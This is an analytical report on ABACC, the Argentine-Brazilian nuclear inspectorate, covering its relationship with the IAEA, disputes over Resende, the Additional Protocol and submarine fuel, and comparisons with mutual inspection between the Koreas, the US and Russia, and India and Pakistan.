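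A deadlock would be less damaging to Brazil than to everyone else. Brazilian inspectors would have counted the assemblies, and Brazilian officials in the Secretariat and the Commission would know about the dispute. Other governments might learn nothing from ABACC, because the Commission reports to Argentina and Brazil, and ABACC may not publish confidential information about a plant without the consent of the country concerned. The agreement requires nobody to inform an outside body until one side suspends or ends it, although the IAEA might discover the problem through its own inspections.

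The Commission can look for a compromise earlier by asking the two countries to form a group of experts. It did this in July 2005, while Brazil and the IAEA were negotiating how inspectors would check the Resende plant. Argentine and Brazilian specialists met in Rio for two days, considered the inspection plan suitable, and suggested studying whether the surveillance system could transmit a signal confirming that it was working. ABACC later introduced such remote signals at power reactors in both countries. The episode shows that the two sides can settle a technical question quickly, but it did not involve an accusation that Brazil had broken the rules.

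### The workload since 2020

In 2025 ABACC had 75 facilities under safeguards, holding 4,780 significant quantities of nuclear material. It carried out 119 inspections, with 98 inspectors on its list and 45 surveillance cameras installed, according to ABACC. Most of the material is probably plutonium still inside spent reactor fuel, so it is not ready for use in weapons.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2025 |
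|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 114 | 107 | 119 |
| Inspector-days | 889 | 1,136 | No published total |
| Significant quantities | About 4,050 | 4,226 | 4,780 |
| Cameras | 34 | 44 | 45 |
| Samples of nuclear material | 34 | 38 | 45 |

The amount of material for 2020 is an estimate, based on ABACC's statement that the total grew by 4.4 per cent during 2021:

4,226 ÷ 1.044 ≈ 4,050

Between 2020 and 2025, the amount of nuclear material under ABACC safeguards grew by about 18 per cent, but the number of inspections grew by only 4 per cent. The inspections may still have been as thorough, because spent fuel can sit for years behind seals and cameras, and ABACC had a third more cameras in 2025 than in 2020.

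The number of inspections is also a poor guide to effort. Each inspection took an average of nearly eight inspector-days in 2020 and nearly eleven in 2021, when moving spent fuel from Brazil's Angra 2 reactor to a dry store took up 139 inspector-days in the field. The 119 inspections of 2025 would have needed about 930 inspector-days at the 2020 rate and about 1,260 at the 2021 rate.

These figures are not comparable with the IAEA's person-days, which count only time at a facility. ABACC's figures include preparation and report writing, and its 2023 total also included travel. *Three Decades of ABACC* (Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) reports that total as 874 inspector-days, for about 167 inspections and visits. In other years, the visits, in which inspectors check that a plant still matches its declared design, are a separate category. There were 70 visits in 2020, so if the 889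 inspector-days covered them too, the average inspection took less than eight inspector-days.

### Insiders as inspectors

ABACC's officials regard its inspectors' technical knowledge as the agency's main advantage. Sonia Fernández Moreno, one of its two directors of planning and evaluation, told Dunlap in 2014 that IAEA inspectors may examine technology they do not know in detail, whereas ABACC's teams know the specifics of every plant they visit. She was not a neutral judge, but the claim is plausible. An engineer who makes reactor fuel knows where scrap tends to collect and how much is normal, and so would be hard to fool with a poor explanation.

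These inspectors may also find it awkward to accuse their counterparts. An Argentine inspector goes home to a job in an industry that Brazilians will soon inspect, and may hope that being lenient in Brazil will make them lenient in Argentina. The two industries are small, and their engineers have done business with each other since 1980. There is no public evidence that any inspector has gone easy on a plant, and the Secretariat's mixed staff would make leniency harder to hide, although they come from the same two nuclear communities.

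The two governments have a stronger motive to be strict, but it varies with how worried they are. Argentina did not press Brazil about the shafts at Cachimbo in 1986, when relations were good, and an inspectorate run by two friendly governments could become complacent in the same way. ABACC's fixed yearly programme gives some protection because inspections go ahead whether or not anyone is suspicious. ABACC completed all of its planned inspections in 2020, during the pandemic.

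The small permanent staff is a more practical weakness. In ABACC's first 30 years, the uranium under its control tripled and the plutonium grew fivefold, but the number of officials stayed the same, according to Marzo and colleagues. Cameras and remote signals have made up for some of the staff shortage. Part-time inspectors are also easier to add than permanent staff, and in October 2026 ten new Argentines took the general training course in Buenos Aires. But only a dozen professionals plan the inspections, maintain the equipment and evaluate every report, and a serious dispute at one plant could take up much of their time.

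It is hard to tell from ABACC's record how well it would handle such a dispute. Its 2021 report concluded that both countries had fully complied with the agreement, and it has never published a finding that either country broke it. This is what one would expect if Argentina and Brazil had kept their promises, but also if the inspectors had missed a violation or the two governments had agreed to keep quiet about one. Euratom's record is easier to judge because the European Commission has publicly penalised companies in its own member states.

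ABACC could give outsiders better evidence, without accusing anybody, by publishing how many discrepancies its inspectors find and how long they take to resolve. Its 2021 report gives the number of weighings (169), radiation and other non-destructive measurements (1,545) and seals applied (1,043), but neither of those figures. Bookkeeping mistakes happen at every large nuclear plant, so an inspectorate that regularly reported finding some would be easier to believe when it reported finding nothing worse.

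## Whether ABACC can replace IAEA inspection

ABACC cannot replace IAEA inspection under the agreements now in force. In December 1991, five months after founding ABACC, Argentina and Brazil signed the Quadripartite Agreement, under which IAEA inspectors take their own measurements in the plants ABACC inspects. ABACC might still replace part of what the IAEA does or would like to do. This possibility has come up in arguments over how much of a Brazilian enrichment plant inspectors may see, whether mutual inspection makes an Additional Protocol unnecessary, and how to track uranium inside a submarine.

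### What the Quadripartite Agreement requires

The agreement, whose full text is in the Centre for International Law's *Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), took effect on 4 March 1994. The agreement covers all nuclear material in all of the two countries' nuclear activities. The IAEA's model agreement covers only peaceful activities, but Argentina and Brazil had already promised each other at Guadalajara that all their nuclear activities would be peaceful.

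Under Article 2, the IAEA must verify ABACC's findings partly through its own measurements and observations. As under Euratom's 1973 agreement, it must also take account of how effective the regional system is and avoid unnecessary duplication. If the regional system has a good record, the IAEA can therefore take fewer measurements in Argentina and Brazil, but it cannot stop taking them altogether.

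The IAEA depends on ABACC for accounting reports on nuclear material. Within 30 days of the end of each month, ABACC must report every change in the stock of each material balance area. The IAEA uses these reports to keep its own inventory for each country, which it corrects when its inspectors' findings differ. Even so, the two bodies must reach independent conclusions, a requirement that NTI lists among the principles for carrying out the agreement.

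Several clauses protect industrial secrets:

- If a country considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, IAEA staff must study the documents at the offices of that country or of ABACC. They get no copy, but they can come back and look again.
- A country may ask for a separate material balance area around a secret step in a process. Inspectors then measure what enters and leaves without watching the step itself.
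- At especially sensitive plants, the IAEA may choose its measuring points so as to protect secrets, provided that it can still do its job.

The agreement provides much stronger remedies than ABACC's own rules, which provide no arbitrator. Most disputes that the parties cannot settle go to a panel of five arbitrators. The two countries and ABACC together appoint two, the IAEA appoints two, and those four elect the chair. The IAEA's Board of Governors can also demand urgent action from either country or ABACC without waiting for the arbitrators.

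The IAEA's Board of Governors may report a case to the United Nations if it finds that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. The Board does not have to prove diversion. A country could therefore be reported to the Security Council for obstructing inspectors. ABACC has no comparable power, so even perfect ABACC inspections would not replace this part of the IAEA's role.

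The Quadripartite Agreement lasts only as long as Argentina and Brazil remain parties to their bilateral agreement, which either can leave on six months' notice. If mutual inspection collapsed, the legal basis for IAEA inspection would end too. Both countries have since joined the NPT, which would oblige them to negotiate a new safeguards agreement, but IAEA inspection could lapse in the meantime, just when relations between them had broken down.

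### The screened centrifuges at Resende

In 2004, while preparing to open its commercial enrichment plant at Resende, Brazil put up screens to stop IAEA inspectors from seeing the centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate its isotopes. Pipes link many centrifuges into a cascade, in which each stage enriches the uranium a little further.

Brazil said that its navy had developed the machines and that it wanted to protect the design from competitors. Some foreign critics suspected Brazil was hiding where the design had come from. The IAEA was concerned only with whether it could show that the plant was not producing material for a bomb.

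Inspectors can learn a lot without seeing the machines. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, of which 0.711 per cent is uranium-235. It produces 100 kg enriched to 4 per cent and 900 kg of leftover uranium at 0.346 per cent.

Uranium-235 going in: 1,000 × 0.00711 = 7.11 kg

Uranium-235 coming out: (100 × 0.04) + (900 × 0.00346) ≈ 7.11 kg

The two figures match, so the declared uranium is all there. If the operator had removed 5 kg of uranium enriched to 20 per cent, 1 kg of uranium-235 would be missing, and inspectors would have good reason to ask about it.

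This check fails if the screens hide another way to move uranium in and out. An operator could then feed in unreported uranium and take out highly enriched uranium, and the declared accounts would still balance. So the pipes and valves matter more to an inspector than the centrifuges. They show whether there is an unreported connection and whether someone has rearranged the cascade to reach a higher enrichment. Swipe samples also help, because a few particles of highly enriched uranium on a pipe or glove would be hard to explain at a plant that makes reactor fuel.

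Brazil and the IAEA reached a compromise in late 2004. The centrifuges stayed behind screens, but inspectors got a better view of the pipes and valves around them. The plant opened in 2006.

ABACC could not have settled this for the IAEA. The Argentine and Brazilian specialists its Commission convened in 2005 judged the inspection plan suitable, but their opinion was worth more to Argentina than to anyone else. The screen would have blocked an Argentine inspector's view as much as an IAEA inspector's. Argentina also had its own enrichment technology to protect, so it may have welcomed a precedent for screens. Other governments therefore had reason to discount Argentina's approval, even if it was honest.

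Like ABACC, the IAEA accepted a partly hidden plant at Resende. Its inspectors had no great technical advantage over ABACC's and probably knew less about Brazil's programme. The IAEA's acceptance carried more weight abroad because the agency had no centrifuges of its own to protect and did not need to stay on good terms with a neighbouring country.

### Whether ABACC makes an Additional Protocol unnecessary

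Resende was a declared plant, but the longer dispute is about places that Argentina and Brazil do not have to declare. Both have refused to conclude an Additional Protocol, which would oblige them to tell the IAEA about activities such as making centrifuge parts and researching enrichment without nuclear material. Inspectors could then visit the sites, usually at 24 hours' notice. A country may protect commercial secrets during these visits, so secrecy alone is not a decisive objection.

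The argument for replacing IAEA inspection with ABACC is that neighbours know each other's nuclear industries well. An Argentine engineer might hear that a Brazilian supplier had received an unusually large order for vacuum pumps, or notice that several good colleagues had stopped coming to conferences. ABACC can also make special inspections, including at additional places, when it considers the information from a country and from routine inspections inadequate.

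But special inspections depend on somebody already having a doubt, whereas the Protocol routinely gives the IAEA new information and access. The historical record is also discouraging. ABACC's inspectors have learned far more about both industries than was known before the agency existed, but in that earlier period Brazil failed to discover Argentina's secret plant at Pilcaniyeu, which is the kind of facility an Additional Protocol is meant to reveal.

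The Nuclear Suppliers Group gave ABACC some support in June 2011, when the group tightened its conditions for exporting technology to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. A buyer would normally need an Additional Protocol, but until it had one, suppliers would accept safeguards under an arrangement like the one among Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA.

NTI describes this as recognition of the Quadripartite Agreement as an alternative to the Protocol, but the concession applied to only one kind of export, was supposed to be temporary, and left every IAEA inspection in place. Argentina and Brazil both belonged to the group, which decides by consensus, so either could have blocked a rule that excluded it. The other suppliers may have thought ABACC good enough, or may simply have wanted to get the new rules adopted.

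Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich (2012), in *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers*, criticised the decision, although they acknowledged that the two countries worked under "a strict model of safeguards inspections". Even the strictest inspections of 75 declared sites can reveal nothing about an undeclared one. The temporary exemption also had no deadline, and fifteen years later it looks fairly permanent. A country that can buy the technology without a Protocol has less reason to sign one.

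Brazil's reply is partly legal. In a statement to the NPT review conference on 5 May, Brazil (2026) argued that the treaty requires only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and that Additional Protocols are voluntary. It is right that belonging to the treaty does not by itself oblige a country to sign a Protocol. Brazil also tied further non-proliferation commitments to disarmament by the nuclear-weapon states, a complaint that goes back to Argentina and Brazil's old resentment of the NPT.

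Brazil also argues that its existing inspections give credible assurance because those of ABACC and the IAEA reinforce one another. As evidence, it cited the IAEA's repeated conclusion that no declared nuclear material had been diverted. This is a good answer to anyone who suspects a diversion at Resende, but it does not address worries about a secret plant, since it covers only declared material. Without an Additional Protocol, the IAEA cannot draw its broader conclusion that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

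Argentina has sided with Brazil in this dispute, and the two governments have tried to raise ABACC's standing. In their *Request for the inclusion of a supplementary item* (2025), they asked the UN General Assembly to consider giving ABACC observer status. That would help ABACC become better known, but it would not give anyone access to additional buildings.

Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who heads the IAEA, argued the opposite at ABACC's thirtieth anniversary. According to the IAEA, he praised ABACC for helping to end a potentially disastrous arms race. But he said both countries' nuclear programmes had grown greatly since 1991, with Brazil planning more nuclear power and Argentina exporting research reactors. He wanted ABACC and verification strengthened to keep pace, and said Additional Protocols would be a step towards that.

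The disagreement had not narrowed much by late 2026. Japan regards a comprehensive agreement plus an Additional Protocol as "the current verification standard" (Shimizu, 2025, *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). The NPT review conference might have produced agreed language on the subject, but it ended on 22 May 2026 without consensus. It was the third in a row to fail (Rauf, 2026, *The Bomb Wins Again*).

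On 18 November, Grossi called the inspection terms of a planned US-Saudi nuclear deal "very satisfactory", although they include no Additional Protocol. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*, reports that American lawmakers had yet to approve the deal. Non-proliferation experts had criticised it for not barring Saudi Arabia from enrichment or reprocessing.

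Argentina and Brazil can now point out that the head of the IAEA does not always insist on an Additional Protocol. This would help their case more if they offered the IAEA extra access in some other way. ABACC's inspections do not give the IAEA that access, because ABACC carries them out itself.

### Uranium for a nuclear submarine

Brazil's planned nuclear submarine and its land-based prototype reactor will both use uranium that would normally be under safeguards. The navy regards parts of the technology as secret, and no inspector can visit a submarine on patrol. ABACC stops inspecting the fuel while it is in use, and Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement covers the IAEA's role.

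Article 13 lets a country use safeguarded material in a submarine under "special procedures", on the following terms:

- The country informs the IAEA, through ABACC, and states that it will not use the material for nuclear explosives while the procedures apply.
- The procedures last only while the material is in use for propulsion. Ordinary safeguards resume as soon as it goes back to another nuclear activity.
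- The IAEA must know the total quantity and composition of the material.
- The IAEA gets no power to approve or reject the submarine, and no classified knowledge of it.

The last two conditions are hard to satisfy together. A navy would like to keep the composition of its fuel secret, but the IAEA cannot account for uranium without knowing how much there is and how enriched it is.

Brazil says that the submarine will carry conventional weapons, will run on low enriched uranium and poses no proliferation risk. Low enriched uranium reduces the risk because it would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb, but the quantities are still not trivial. A hypothetical reactor core with 2,000 kg of uranium enriched to 5 per cent would contain 100 kg of uranium-235, or one and a third significant quantities.

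One possible solution is for inspectors to measure the fuel before it goes into the submarine, seal the reactor compartment, and measure the fuel again when it comes out years later. They would not need to know how the reactor worked, but they would need a way to measure the fuel without learning too much about its design. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) reports that the agency has proposed technical measures to protect classified information about the fuel. It also describes a procedure, tested at the prototype reactor in September 2024, for checking the building against its declared design while protecting sensitive information.

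The talks have been slow, but so has the submarine:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2009 | Brazil gives ABACC and the IAEA technical details of the prototype reactor, and expects an operational submarine by 2021 |
| December 2021 | Brazil tells the IAEA that it wants to begin talks on special procedures |
| May 2022 | Brazil submits its first proposal |
| October and November 2022 | IAEA staff visit the relevant sites and present a proposal of their own |
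| September 2024 | Brazil supplies updated design information for the prototype |
| November 2025 | Japan tells the IAEA's Board that the technical discussions have accelerated |
| May 2026 | Brazil tells the NPT review conference about its regular consultations with both inspectorates |
| September 2026 | The expected date for the submarine is now 2038 |

According to Petrov (2026), in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*, the submarine is 13 years late and the navy says it needs another $194 million a year. The delay gives the negotiators more time, but they cannot wait until 2038 because the prototype on land will need fuel before the submarine does.

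On 3 November 2026, ABACC hosted the 24th meeting of the Quadripartite Agreement's Liaison Committee in Rio de Janeiro. The IAEA, ABACC, both countries' nuclear regulators and both foreign ministries sent representatives. The committee is the highest-level one under the agreement, and much of its business is routine. In 2023 it reviewed the previous year's inspection results and discussed problems in applying safeguards, according to ABACC's *21st Meeting of the Liaison Committee (LC) of the Quadripartite Safeguards Agreement*. The committee is useful for working through disagreements, but it does not make the final decision on the submarine. Once Brazil and the IAEA finish their arrangement, Grossi will send it to the Board of Governors "for appropriate action".

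ABACC takes part in the talks and in the checks at the prototype, but Article 13 makes the arrangement a matter between Brazil and the IAEA. If ABACC were the only inspectorate, Brazil would have no special procedures to negotiate, because ABACC's own rules already suspend inspection of the fuel. Argentina may be content with that, but other governments want the IAEA to be able to confirm that the uranium has not gone into a weapon.

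Australia, which is acquiring nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help, is negotiating an arrangement similar to Brazil's. The news agency IDN argues that the two cases will set precedents for any other country without nuclear weapons that wants such submarines, and names Japan and South Korea as candidates. If Brazil's arrangement is weak, a country whose neighbours trust it much less than Argentina trusts Brazil could copy it.

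To make a bomb from low enriched submarine fuel, a country would need a plant to enrich it further. The IAEA has extra access to look for such a plant in Australia, under that country's Additional Protocol, but not in Brazil. The European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2025) notes that Australia has also supplied information about its submarine programme under the Protocol.

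The IAEA has had to use France's Protocol to learn about Brazil's programme. In May 2024, after press reports that France would continue helping Brazil with its submarines, the agency asked France for any relevant information. According to the IAEA, France replied in October that it had been helping with the submarines' conventional parts since 2008 and would continue to report whatever its Protocol required.

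Other governments currently see little of the negotiation, and Australia wants to keep it that way. In *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, a statement to the Board, the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, defended every member's right to hold confidential talks with the IAEA's staff. It supported sending the finished arrangement to the Board and opposed any "parallel processes". Australia is not neutral, because its own talks would benefit from the same rule. But its position makes sense only if governments trust the IAEA to negotiate for them. Few would trust ABACC in the same way, since half of its Commission represents the country building the submarine.

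### The collusion problem

In all these disputes, Argentina was easier to satisfy than the rest of the world. This could be because Argentina knows Brazil better or because the two countries would cover for each other, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

Deliberate collusion over a bomb is unlikely. It would have to stay secret despite about a hundred inspectors and a Secretariat with equal numbers from each country, and Argentina would gain very little from a Brazilian weapon. Tacit collusion is easier to imagine. One government could suspect the other but not ask because it decides the relationship matters more, and neither need feel that it is conspiring. Argentina reacted rather like this to the Cachimbo shafts in 1986.

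Suppose that someone diverts uranium from a Brazilian plant. To use invented figures, ABACC's inspectors, who know the plant well, have an 80% chance of detecting the diversion, and the IAEA's inspectors have a 50% chance.

If the two inspectorates work independently, the diversion escapes only when both miss it:

1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9

If Argentina and Brazil collude, ABACC's inspectors may still find the diversion, but nobody else will hear about it from them. The chance that the outside world finds out falls to 0.5, the IAEA's own chance of detecting it. If the IAEA relies on ABACC's measurements instead of taking its own, the chance is zero, even though outsiders would still see two inspectorates at the plant and receive two clean reports.

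Argentina knows whether it is colluding. Other governments have to guess. Suppose that Argentina is honest, and that a cautious outsider puts the chance of collusion at one in four. For ABACC and an independent IAEA together, the outsider's estimate is:

(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.5) = 0.8

The same method gives the other figures in this table:

| Who inspects | Chance of detection, as Argentina sees it | Chance of detection, as the outsider sees it |
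|---|---|---|
| IAEA alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ABACC alone | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| ABACC, with an IAEA that relies on ABACC's measurements | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| ABACC and an independent IAEA | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Adding an independent IAEA to ABACC raises the chance of detection by 0.1 in Argentina's estimate and by 0.2 in the outsider's. Argentina and Brazil could therefore sincerely believe that IAEA inspections add little, while other governments have good reason to insist on them. The less a government trusts the two partners, the more its estimate differs from Argentina's, and a government certain that the two were colluding would get no assurance from ABACC alone.

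ABACC is still valuable to outsiders as a supplement, because an inspectorate they don't fully trust can still be useful when another body is also checking. In the example, adding ABACC to the IAEA raises the outsider's figure from 0.5 to 0.8, despite the suspicion of collusion.

The figure of 0.9 is probably too high, because it assumes that one inspectorate is no more likely to miss something when the other has missed it. Clever concealment could fool both, and both could miss something if they share pictures from a faulty camera. If every trick that worked on ABACC also worked on the IAEA, their combined chance of detection would be only 0.8, even with no collusion.

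This complicates the duty to avoid duplication. The IAEA may lose very little by using ABACC's measurements while the partners are honest. But if they were colluding, only the measurements that the IAEA had dropped as duplicates could expose them. The IAEA refused to let its partnership with Euratom become delegation for much the same reason. It has to be at least as careful with ABACC, because two governments can collude more easily than a whole continent of them.

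## Mutual inspection between other rivals

Collusion is a worry only when two rivals get on well. North and South Korea, which never signed a peace treaty after their war of 1950 to 1953, agreed on 31 December 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear sites, five months after Argentina and Brazil had done the same, but no inspection ever took place. The United States and the Soviet Union had far more weapons aimed at each other, yet by the end of 1991 they had been inspecting each other's missile bases for more than three years.

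### What the two Koreas promised

In the Joint Declaration on the Denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula, North and South Korea agreed to give up nuclear weapons and any plant for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. This went further than the agreement between Argentina and Brazil, which let both countries keep their enrichment plants.

South Korea believed that North Korea was building a large reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, the North's main nuclear centre, to make plutonium for bombs. The North called the building a "radiochemical laboratory". The North had complained since the 1950s about American nuclear weapons in the South. The United States withdrew them in late 1991, and on 18 December President Roh Tae-woo announced that there were none left in the country.

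The declaration dealt with inspection in a single article. The two sides were to inspect objects "chosen by the other side and agreed to by the two sides" (Cheon, 1994, *Regional Non-Nuclear Options from South Korea's Perspective*). Each government could therefore veto any visit. A Joint Nuclear Control Commission, with members from both sides, was to work out the rest. It first met on 19 March 1992 and had about two months to write the rules, so that inspections could start in June.

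### Numbers, challenge inspections and American bases

The commission met 13 times without agreeing on the rules. The two sides' positions, as Cheon and NTI's *Joint Declaration of South and North Korea* describe them, were far apart:

| Issue | South Korea | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Nuclear sites in exchange for nuclear sites, and military bases for military bases | Yongbyon in exchange for American bases in the South |
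| Number | Up to 56 places a year on each side | All the American bases, at the same time as Yongbyon |
| Choice of site | For special inspections, the inspecting side alone | Both sides must agree |
| Notice | 24 hours for special inspections, with no right to refuse | Rejected |

South Korea wanted regular inspections every quarter and up to 12 special inspections a year. Fifty-six places on each side would have meant 112 visits a year, about as many as ABACC makes in Argentina and Brazil, though the two Koreas had never inspected each other before. Of the 56 places, Cheon counts 20 as military, while NTI reports a proposal for 40.

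The South asked for special inspections, also called challenge inspections, which one side could impose on the other, because it wanted a way to find hidden plants. If the North could refuse a visit, it would refuse the ones that mattered. The North replied that inspections without consent violated the declaration. It was right about the wording, because the South had signed a text that required both sides to agree on each site.

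The dispute over American bases was harder to resolve. In December 1991 the South had proposed a trial exchange: the North would inspect Kunsan air base and a civil nuclear site, and the South would inspect Sunchon air base and Yongbyon. The North refused to open its own bases. It argued that the American weapons were the threat, and that Roh's assurance was worth little because he had never controlled them. The South answered that its nuclear plants had been under IAEA safeguards since 1975 and that the North was about to accept the same. It argued that a site already open to the IAEA was a poor exchange for bases that no foreign inspector had seen.

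North Korea's demand had some precedent. Since 1988 the United States had let Soviet inspectors into its missile bases in Western Europe, including Greenham Common in England. But American inspectors had gone to Soviet bases in return, while the North was offering access to only one nuclear complex.

In June 2026 the South Korean government released 3,836 pages of records from the talks, covering 32 rounds of negotiation between December 1991 and January 1993, according to Herald Economy's *사반세기 전 ‘비핵화 공동선언’ 막전막후…남북 32차례 치열한 협상* (2026). At the commission's thirteenth meeting, the South's chairman, Gong Ro-myung, handed over a South Korean newspaper with a photograph of Stalin and the North's leader, Kim Il Sung. The North's chairman, Choe U-jin, tore it up. Gong asked why he was tearing a picture of the Great Leader, and the northern delegation, badly flustered, called it a provocation.

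By then the two sides were also arguing about Team Spirit, a large annual exercise by American and South Korean forces. The South had cancelled the 1992 exercise as a reward for the declaration. In the autumn it said it would hold the next one unless the North allowed at least one inspection by the end of December. The North demanded that the South cancel the exercise first. The last meeting, which NTI dates to 25 January 1993, ended in the same deadlock.

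### Letting in the IAEA and keeping out the neighbour

North Korea did admit inspectors in 1992, but from the IAEA, whereas Argentina in 1985 had preferred its neighbour's.

The North had more to gain from IAEA inspection than from inspection by the South. It needed better relations with the United States and Japan, and both had made international inspection a condition. Admitting South Koreans would also have acknowledged Seoul as an equal in nuclear matters. *North Korea's Nuclear Problem* (Cheon, 2003) describes keeping the South out of these matters as a persistent aim of Northern policy. A government that claims to be the only legitimate one on the peninsula may find a Southern inspector harder to accept than one from another country.

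The IAEA found within months that the North's account of its plutonium did not match the samples. It asked for a special inspection of two more sites, and in March 1993 the North refused and announced that it was leaving the NPT. The IAEA had detected the kind of cheating that the joint commission was supposed to prevent, without help from any neighbour, but it could not make the North allow further inspection.

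An official at the South's unification ministry told Herald Economy that the talks had achieved little because of the North's delaying tactics and the South's weak bargaining position. In 1994 Cheon suggested a compromise in which the South would drop its demand for inspections that could not be refused, and the North would stop asking to inspect every American base. Inspectors would mainly visit nuclear sites, including the uranium mines and refineries that the IAEA did not visit at the time. This was probably the best deal available, but it would have done little to help inspectors find a hidden plant. In 2002, according to NTI, the North admitted to a secret enrichment programme.

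In 2003 Cheon compared several possible inspectorates for North Korea, including one modelled on ABACC in which both Koreas and the IAEA would take part. He preferred it to reviving the joint commission, but thought an arrangement that added the United States was the most feasible. The North tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. In August 2026 the South's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, said pursuing complete denuclearisation was no longer sustainable, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea's nuclear capabilities grow 100,000 times over 30 years* (2026).

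### Soviet and American inspectors at missile bases

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by mid-1991, while inspectors from the other side watched. The treaty gave no role to the IAEA or any other outside body.

Inspectors first checked each side's declared stock, then watched the missiles being destroyed, and later made short-notice visits to confirm that no missiles had been brought back. Each country also kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, to check what left the factory.

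Inspectors at Soviet missile bases had to tell the banned SS-20 from the long-range SS-25, which was still allowed and looked much the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors used a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so their readings differed. Inspectors could identify the missile without opening it, and the Soviet Union did not have to reveal how its warheads worked.

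New START, which took effect on 5 February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It too relied on visits by the other side, with a yearly quota:

| Treaty | Years | Short-notice inspections a year by each side |
|---|---|---|
| INF | 1988–1991 | 20 |
| INF | 1991–1996 | 15 |
| INF | 1996–2001 | 10 |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 18 |

Over 13 years, the INF quotas allowed each side this many short-notice inspections:

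(3 × 20) + (5 × 15) + (5 × 10) = 185

These quotas are small compared with the 56 places a year that South Korea wanted to see in a much smaller country. They were enough because the two sides had already exchanged detailed lists of their weapons and sites, so inspectors only had to check that the lists were accurate. Under New START, a team flew to an agreed airport and, after landing, named the base it wanted to see. The hosts could not refuse a base on the list. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The hosts could cover the warheads, much as Brazil screened its centrifuges at Resende, as long as the inspectors could still count the warheads.

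Up to ten of the 18 yearly inspections could go to bases with deployed weapons. Suppose that a country secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and the other side checked ten missiles a year, chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one violation would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

After two years it would be 0.88. A government might take that risk once, but it would struggle to keep up a large violation for long.

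The method had a serious gap because inspectors had no right to search for missiles at unlisted sites. Each side relied on its satellites for that. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 because it had concluded that Russia was deploying a banned cruise missile.

### How New START inspections ended

American and Russian inspectors made 328 visits under New START. Both sides using their full quota for nine years would account for nearly all of them:

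2 × 18 × 9 = 324

In March 2020 the two governments paused inspections because of the pandemic, and they never resumed. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That August it closed its bases to American inspectors, saying that Western sanctions made it too hard for its inspectors to travel to the United States. On 21 February 2023 it suspended the treaty (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*), though it said it would keep to the limits. *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* (Drozdenko, 2026) describes the suspension as an attempt to discourage American aid to Ukraine.

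The treaty ran for nearly six of its 15 years without inspections. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile, so only inspectors could have done much to settle the question.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending the inspections and the twice-yearly exchange of data, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* In September 2025, Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but did not take up the offer. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that on the day the treaty expired he called instead for a "new,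 improved, and modernized Treaty".

The United States wants a new agreement that covers all Russian nuclear weapons and addresses China's growing arsenal. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said on 6 February that his country would not join nuclear disarmament talks at this stage (Arms Control Association, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Accounts differ on where the United States and Russia stood that month. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* cited reports that the two had agreed to keep talking about a successor to New START, while the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) said there were no active negotiations.

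Throughout these years the inspections reassured almost nobody except the two parties. China, Britain and France sent no inspectors and saw only the summary figures the two governments chose to publish. Few countries complained, partly because the treaties dealt with the balance between two arsenals. By contrast, a promise to have no weapons at all, like Argentina's, matters to every neighbour and to every NPT member that has made the same promise.

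### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons and have fought several wars. A 1988 agreement bars them from attacking each other's nuclear installations, and every 1 January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites and their map coordinates. Neither country inspects the other's sites, so neither can check that the list it receives is complete. Each has some reason to list every site, since the other's air force may not know to avoid a plant that is left off. But a government that wants to hide a plant may decide that secrecy protects it better.

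India and Pakistan kept up the exchange through the Kargil war of 1999 and later crises. It takes little effort, places the same obligation on both countries, and does not require either to admit inspectors. These are good qualities in a first step, but the two countries have not taken a second step in more than thirty years.

### Proposals to copy ABACC

In 2010 Antonio Oliveira, ABACC's Argentine secretary, proposed its system for the Middle East, the two Koreas, and India and Pakistan (Valente 2010, *Nuclear Safeguards System an Example for the World*). But he also said the system works well because Argentina and Brazil have very good relations and "have no conflicts", which was not true of the other places he named.

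South Korea showed the most interest in ABACC. One of its research institutes held a workshop on ABACC in February 1995, and its nuclear control institute has had a technical cooperation agreement with ABACC since 2006. The two renew the agreement every two years, and North Korea is not part of it.

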